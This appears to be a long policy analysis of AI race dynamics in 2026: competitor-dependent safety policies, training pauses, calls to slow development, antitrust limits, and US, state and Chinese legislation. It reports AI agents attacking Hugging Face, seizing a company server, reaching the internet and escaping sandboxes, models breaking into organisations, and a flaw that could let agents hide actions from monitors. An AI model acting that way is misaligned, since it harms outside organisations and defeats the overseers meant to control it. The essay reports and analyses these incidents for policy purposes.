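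Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains three narrower promises that depend on competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
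- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay until it can.
- **One competitor finds a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic promises no delay in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that people who worry about race dynamics have in mind. The condition about a lead resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals' unreleased models to be sure that either of its two promises to delay applied, and it admits that it often won't have enough information.

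Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

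This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, because Anthropic itself says that rivalry made it withdraw a safety promise. But Anthropic also said it could no longer specify far in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous or which safeguards would be enough, and a promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

Version 3.0 also kept some commitments that don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic said it would maintain at least its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to seek outside reviews of these reports. So the company weakened its promise about what it would do in the most dangerous case, without necessarily reducing its precautions at the time.

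Many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider all such commitments worthless. He thinks The Wall Street Journal oversimplified the decision by blaming competitive pressure, but wasn't wrong. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors. It took effect on 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

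### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals. In April 2025 it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

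This clause has a reasonable justification. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, OpenAI may prevent little harm by withholding the same help. But the clause also gives a careful company a reason to relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless. If several companies adopted similar clauses, they could all become less safe while each stayed slightly safer than the worst competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

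Outsiders can monitor OpenAI's clause more easily than Anthropic's. A rival's release is public, and OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay depends on whether it believes it has a significant lead.

Neither clause exempts a company from the law. OpenAI covers its duties under the EU AI Act in a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. A careless competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to relax its voluntary precautions, but not those the Act requires.

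### What the companies paused in 2026

| Company | What it stopped | When | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations |
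| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause and said that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. The pause was partial, and OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to deploy. Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

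The September pause was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed the flaws and mistakes and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

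OpenAI evidently used the time well. But it announced the restart only on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had said that they found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

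Between these two pauses, OpenAI released a more dangerous model than any it had sold before, restricting what customers could do with it instead of withholding it. On 1 September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and two days later it began giving selected organisations access. Paying ChatGPT users were to get access in the following days. According to OpenAI, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities.

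Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning that no lab had solved alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside other AI researchers calling for restraint.

### Did OpenAI fall behind?

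OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, xAI released Grok 4.6 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a test version of V4 Flash. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before that pause ended.

OpenAI did lose its place at the top of one comparison, the Intelligence Index compiled by Artificial Analysis. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with 53 points each. By 29 September, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's pause began, so the model would probably have taken the lead anyway. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more, since that model could have competed with Opus 5.5 in October.

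By a rough calculation, the pause itself also appears to have set OpenAI back only slightly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every three to four months, a company that makes no progress for 11 days falls behind by about a tenth of a doubling, or 6% to 9% in task length. After two weeks, it would be 8% to 11% behind. OpenAI kept doing other work during the pause, so it probably lost less than this.

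This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to stop and fix a problem, because they can do so and remain competitive. However, it makes the pauses a weak test of premise 1, because a company that accepts an 11-day delay might still refuse a six-month one, which could set it back by one and a half to two doublings.

### The appeals for a common slowdown

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

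He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought a slowdown would be more useful than it would have been in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers. He thought an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

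Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

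He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should also work on voluntary standards because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly. That reason is premise 3, and he uses it to argue for cooperation between rivals.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said his company would adopt outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow down, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest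 Test*.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. His example shows that a company can delay one product without an agreement, but not that it would slow its research for a year while others continued.

### Which promises the companies had kept by December

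Anthropic largely kept its promise about evaluators. In October it gave a team from METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly.

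OpenAI's version was more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task, and OpenAI gives it the internal resources it needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests.

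The fourth is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. It will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped" and says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker commitment, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He seems right that they fall short, since four months of access for a particular task is less than an employee gets. But OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still do more.

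Rivalry seems to have helped here. Altman made his promise in direct response to Amodei's, and nobody had forced either company to act. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he claims, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is the opposite of premise 1, although the evidence comes from Amodei, whose company benefits from the story.

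The companies had made much less progress on the pace of development itself. In November Amodei was still only proposing limits on it, now as principles for legislation, though he said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

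### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

The main reason they give for not pausing alone is the one in Anthropic's policy, that a careful company would fall behind while careless ones carried on. Similarly, in Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduced the risk much less than a common rule did. But this argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one, as OpenAI's experience in September suggests.

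Investors can also pressure developers not to pause. Anthropic has submitted a confidential draft filing for a possible public share offering, and xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. People who buy shares at a high price expect fast growth, and a company that delays its next model may disappoint them. This pressure is not a legal obligation, at least for Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation whose directors can weigh the company's mission against shareholders' profits.

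Companies may also fear losing researchers to a rival with better models, but the most visible pressure from staff in 2026 was for caution. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

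### The antitrust problem

If no company can slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by several companies to delay better products could look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output.

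AI companies that agreed to limit their speed might not be able to defend the agreement in court on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the court held that the supposed dangers of competition itself could not justify the ban. AI companies would be making a similar argument, though a court might treat a narrow safety standard more leniently.

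Each company can still legally slow down on its own. Companies can also lobby together for a law that restrains them all, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or require the same precautions from every company. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can hold back without a formal agreement if each can see what the other is doing. Outside evaluators could provide some of that visibility by publishing their findings.

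Antitrust law therefore helps explain why companies have not agreed among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI, and why they ask governments to impose a limit, but not why any single company keeps developing it as fast as it can.

### Are the appeals sincere?

Some critics think calls for a slowdown mostly benefit the companies that make them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two consecutive profitable quarters, and is preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry shouldn't police itself.

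A leading company could gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead, from safety rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford, and from publicity that makes its product sound powerful. Alberto reports that some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as a "marketing ploy" before the share offering, while others thought he hadn't gone nearly far enough.

The publicity explanation doesn't easily account for everything the companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders look for embarrassing flaws, and OpenAI shelved a model it could have sold. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic, at least, eventually gave up much of it. Coxon also criticised both companies when he left, which was not good publicity for either.

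Alex Bores, a New York legislator, makes a more damaging objection. He says technology companies have often asked for regulation while paying lobbyists to fight it, and he cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Those efforts would support premise 4, that rivalry weakens the law, if OpenAI opposed the audits because they would put it at a disadvantage against its rivals, but it may have just disliked the cost. Either way, a company that supports audits in principle but fights bills requiring them is asking the public to rely on its goodwill.

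### Pausing after harm and before it

OpenAI announced its August pause 38 days after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Earlier warnings had not led to a similar pause, even when agents took over one of the company's servers in early July. Anthropic's halts also came after its models broke into other organisations.

By September OpenAI had become much quicker to react. It stopped training on the day a model reached the internet, before anyone had reported serious harm from that incident, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. Meta also delayed the release of Muse. The summer's accidents probably made companies take smaller warnings more seriously, as legislatures often do after a crisis.

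Voluntary pauses can therefore help after an accident that a company notices and survives. They protect much less reliably against the first serious accident, and an irreversible one would leave no chance to learn from it. A company must also know that something is wrong before it can respond by pausing, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover that its agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare system.

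Even a pause that comes early enough may fail to prevent harm if it covers only release. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, or withholding new capabilities from the public as Musk suggests, protects people from misuse by customers but not from harm the model might cause during tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

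## American legislation and the argument from rivalry with China

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that governments should restrain every developer at once. By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois had. California's law had been in effect for 11 months. State legislators faced the same companies and the same rivalry with China as Congress did, so comparing them with Congress helps test premise 4, that rivalry weakens or delays the law.

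### A veto and three state laws

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for operations. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

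OpenAI had opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and he argued for federal rules instead on grounds of national security and competitiveness. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The two companies are direct competitors and the bill would have applied to both, so competition alone can't explain why OpenAI opposed it.

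A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower replacement. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed a tougher RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these maximums down to $1 million and $3 million before she signed it in December 2025. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which also covers only the largest models, in May 2026.

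| | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly audit | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | None (vetoed) |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
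| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied the accusation. California's legislators have also considered who should check such claims. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 was a bill to require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

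California took just under two years to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect, even with a veto in between, while the EU took more than five years to reach enforcement. California was faster partly because it accepted a weaker law. SB 53 requires developers to publish their precautions and follow them, but it sets no standard for how good those precautions must be.

### Where the White House stepped in

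Utah nearly passed a similar law, HB 286, written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. The bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. If they ran popular chatbots that minors could access, they would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

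Fiefia's AI bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though another report says that Fiefia withdrew it, which may describe the same event. Republican voters don't seem to have minded the bill. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce it.

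In May 2026, Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to assess whether their systems discriminated in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

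The administration had been trying to override state AI laws for some time. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

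None of these measures is a statute, and an executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days after Trump signed his order. But a state legislature may drop a bill if it expects a lawsuit or the loss of federal money, as may have happened in Utah.

### The voluntary accord

Trump has preferred making agreements with AI companies to regulating them. On 29 September 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but courts cannot enforce it.

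The accord covers the main American rivals, which should reassure a company that fears being the only careful one. The accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its outside evaluators in November. But a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty, and Gan's model suggests that audits alone would not slow the race.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

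Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, 12 days after the attack. The draft that Lieu posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The sponsors already had a bill drafted and later cited the attack in support of it, so the 12-day gap is little evidence of how fast Congress can write a law.

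The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules. Companies would have to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their most expensive systems, and would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The department could then order a shutdown or a milder measure. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that disobeyed an emergency order.

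OpenAI could have argued that the attack fell outside the bill for any of three reasons.

First, a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's evaluation was still running.

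Second, the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others. This excludes the unreleased model behind most of the attack. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) also mentions GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that this limit does not exclude, but that model played only a small part in the attack.

Third, the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this exempts every new model until at least the January after its release, because a model launched in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. The department could avoid this by treating all of ChatGPT as one system, or by changing the definition, which the bill requires it to update every year.

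The bill as drafted would therefore probably have missed the attack, although its threshold for harm is low enough. Unlike SB 53, it counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The sponsors could fix the gap by covering internal models and dropping the exception for tests that affect outsiders. Even then, a power to order a shutdown would have helped little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but didn't connect them to the attack until a week after it ended.

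### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more promising bill on the same day. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), classifies "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests, and requires developers to report such incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if OpenAI's staff had recognised the server takeover they discovered on 5 July as one, their report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack.

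The other duties depend on a developer's size, measured over three years:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions are good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

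The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones would last 90 days and be renewable. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds unless another law expressly allowed it. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, companies could use this clause to challenge the shutdown power in the Kill Switch Act.

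If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, its main duties would still take a while to apply. The department would have until late August to write the rules, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks and arrange audits. If the department licensed the first verifier as soon as its rules were ready, the largest developers would have until August 2028 to hire one. At the recent doubling rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of between 23 and 64 in the 18 months after the Act became law.

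Most of the argument about the bill concerns pre-emption. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for only three years, but the July bill sets no time limit. It also appears to leave a gap, because the ban on state duties has no delayed start and the federal frameworks aren't due for a year. For some months, California might be unable to enforce its law while no federal duty had replaced it.

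In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year version, and in September 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to pre-empt state laws at all. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave in force any state law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December and that she may go ahead without him.

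### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Over half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the new majorities, which take over in January 2027, are too small to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill must also survive a possible presidential veto. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have.

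Members who want regulation also propose very different measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the main plans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until other safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who release unauthorised systems. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal standards institute to lead model testing, Senator Maria Cantwell wants prompt incident reports, and Wiener wants independently verified safety standards with fines.

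In September, before the election, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block an unsafe release, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cantwell, who opposes a broad override of state laws, is likely to replace Cruz as head of the committee responsible.

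Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress meets on 3 January. He told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done", and House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post. But the bill was still in committee in late November. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican whose milder bill would leave companies in control of the switch, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session too.

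The AI measure with the best chance of passing Congress this year would restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Members want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and the leaders of both parties in the House support the plan.

Federal rules on incident reporting look more likely in 2027 than a pause, since both parties have sponsored them and they cost developers relatively little. Three people with very different interests discussed the prospects for federal legislation in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. States may move faster, because Democrats will hold 30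 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation often say it would let China overtake the United States. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

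Some good evidence supports the argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, just ahead of two other Chinese models, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The gap is clear, but not large for free software. If AI gives a country an advantage in cyberattacks or weapons research, an American government has reason to worry about losing a seven-month lead.

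The risk a law poses to that lead depends on how long it delays American developers. A six-month delay would use up most of the lead, while two weeks of extra testing would use up about 7%. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not make developers wait for permission to release a model. They require documents, audits and reports, which a company can mostly prepare while it develops the model, and the FRONTIER Act's suspensions are for emergencies. The China argument is therefore weak against these laws. Unless China stopped too, it is much stronger against the plan by Sanders and Casar, which would stop advanced development until a federal agency was set up.

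*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, attacks the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief the Regulation Sacrifice and says it rests on three false promises.

The first is a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. But someone who thinks a short lead could be decisive can use the same figures to argue for protecting every month of it. A short lead might be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development, or if whoever first finds the flaws in an enemy's software can exploit them before anyone repairs them. Abiri's argument is more convincing for ordinary commercial products, which competitors can copy.

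The second promise is that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is helpful but indirect, because a safety audit may not create demand for safer AI models the way an emissions standard creates demand for cleaner cars.

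The third is better national security, and here Abiri's reply seems strongest. A country that removes its safeguards makes it easier for enemies to steal or misuse what its own companies build. He expects this to help propagandists first, then people seeking biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with systems they can't control. The attack on Hugging Face supports the last worry, since no Chinese developer was involved.

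The Trump administration's own chip policy also weakens the China argument. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments. Selling China that many chips would probably do more to help it catch up than making American companies publish safety plans.

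### China's rules and the talks with Beijing

China regulates AI too. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content. Rules for services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some custom agents because of the rules.

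Chinese developers are regulated too, and China's rules have not stopped them from staying within months of the American frontier. However, the rules serve political censorship as well as safety, and the 2023 measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an attack by agents in an internal test. An American company that had to meet strict containment rules could still fairly complain that its Chinese rivals did not have to.

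The two governments could deal with that complaint together. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government has promised to limit what its companies build, but the incident channel is a sensible start because each side can use it without inspecting the other's laboratories.

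### Three different causes of delay

People often blame "the race" for the lack of a federal law. The phrase can mean competition between companies or rivalry with China, and Congress may be divided for other reasons.

Competition between companies explains the least. The technology industry has lobbied against state laws. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which Schruers runs, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. The association also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. These are complaints about the cost of many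 different rules. Companies that lobby together against a rule are protecting a shared interest, not trying to stay ahead of one another.

AI developers have often disagreed when they have acted separately. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Competition may have influenced both donations, but it did not make the whole industry oppose safety laws.

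Rivalry with China explains more, especially in the White House. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race, and Trump's executive order gave a similar reason. But the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban suggests that the argument had limited influence in Congress. According to WPXI, Trump also believes that AI drives the stock market, which gives him another reason to resist regulation.

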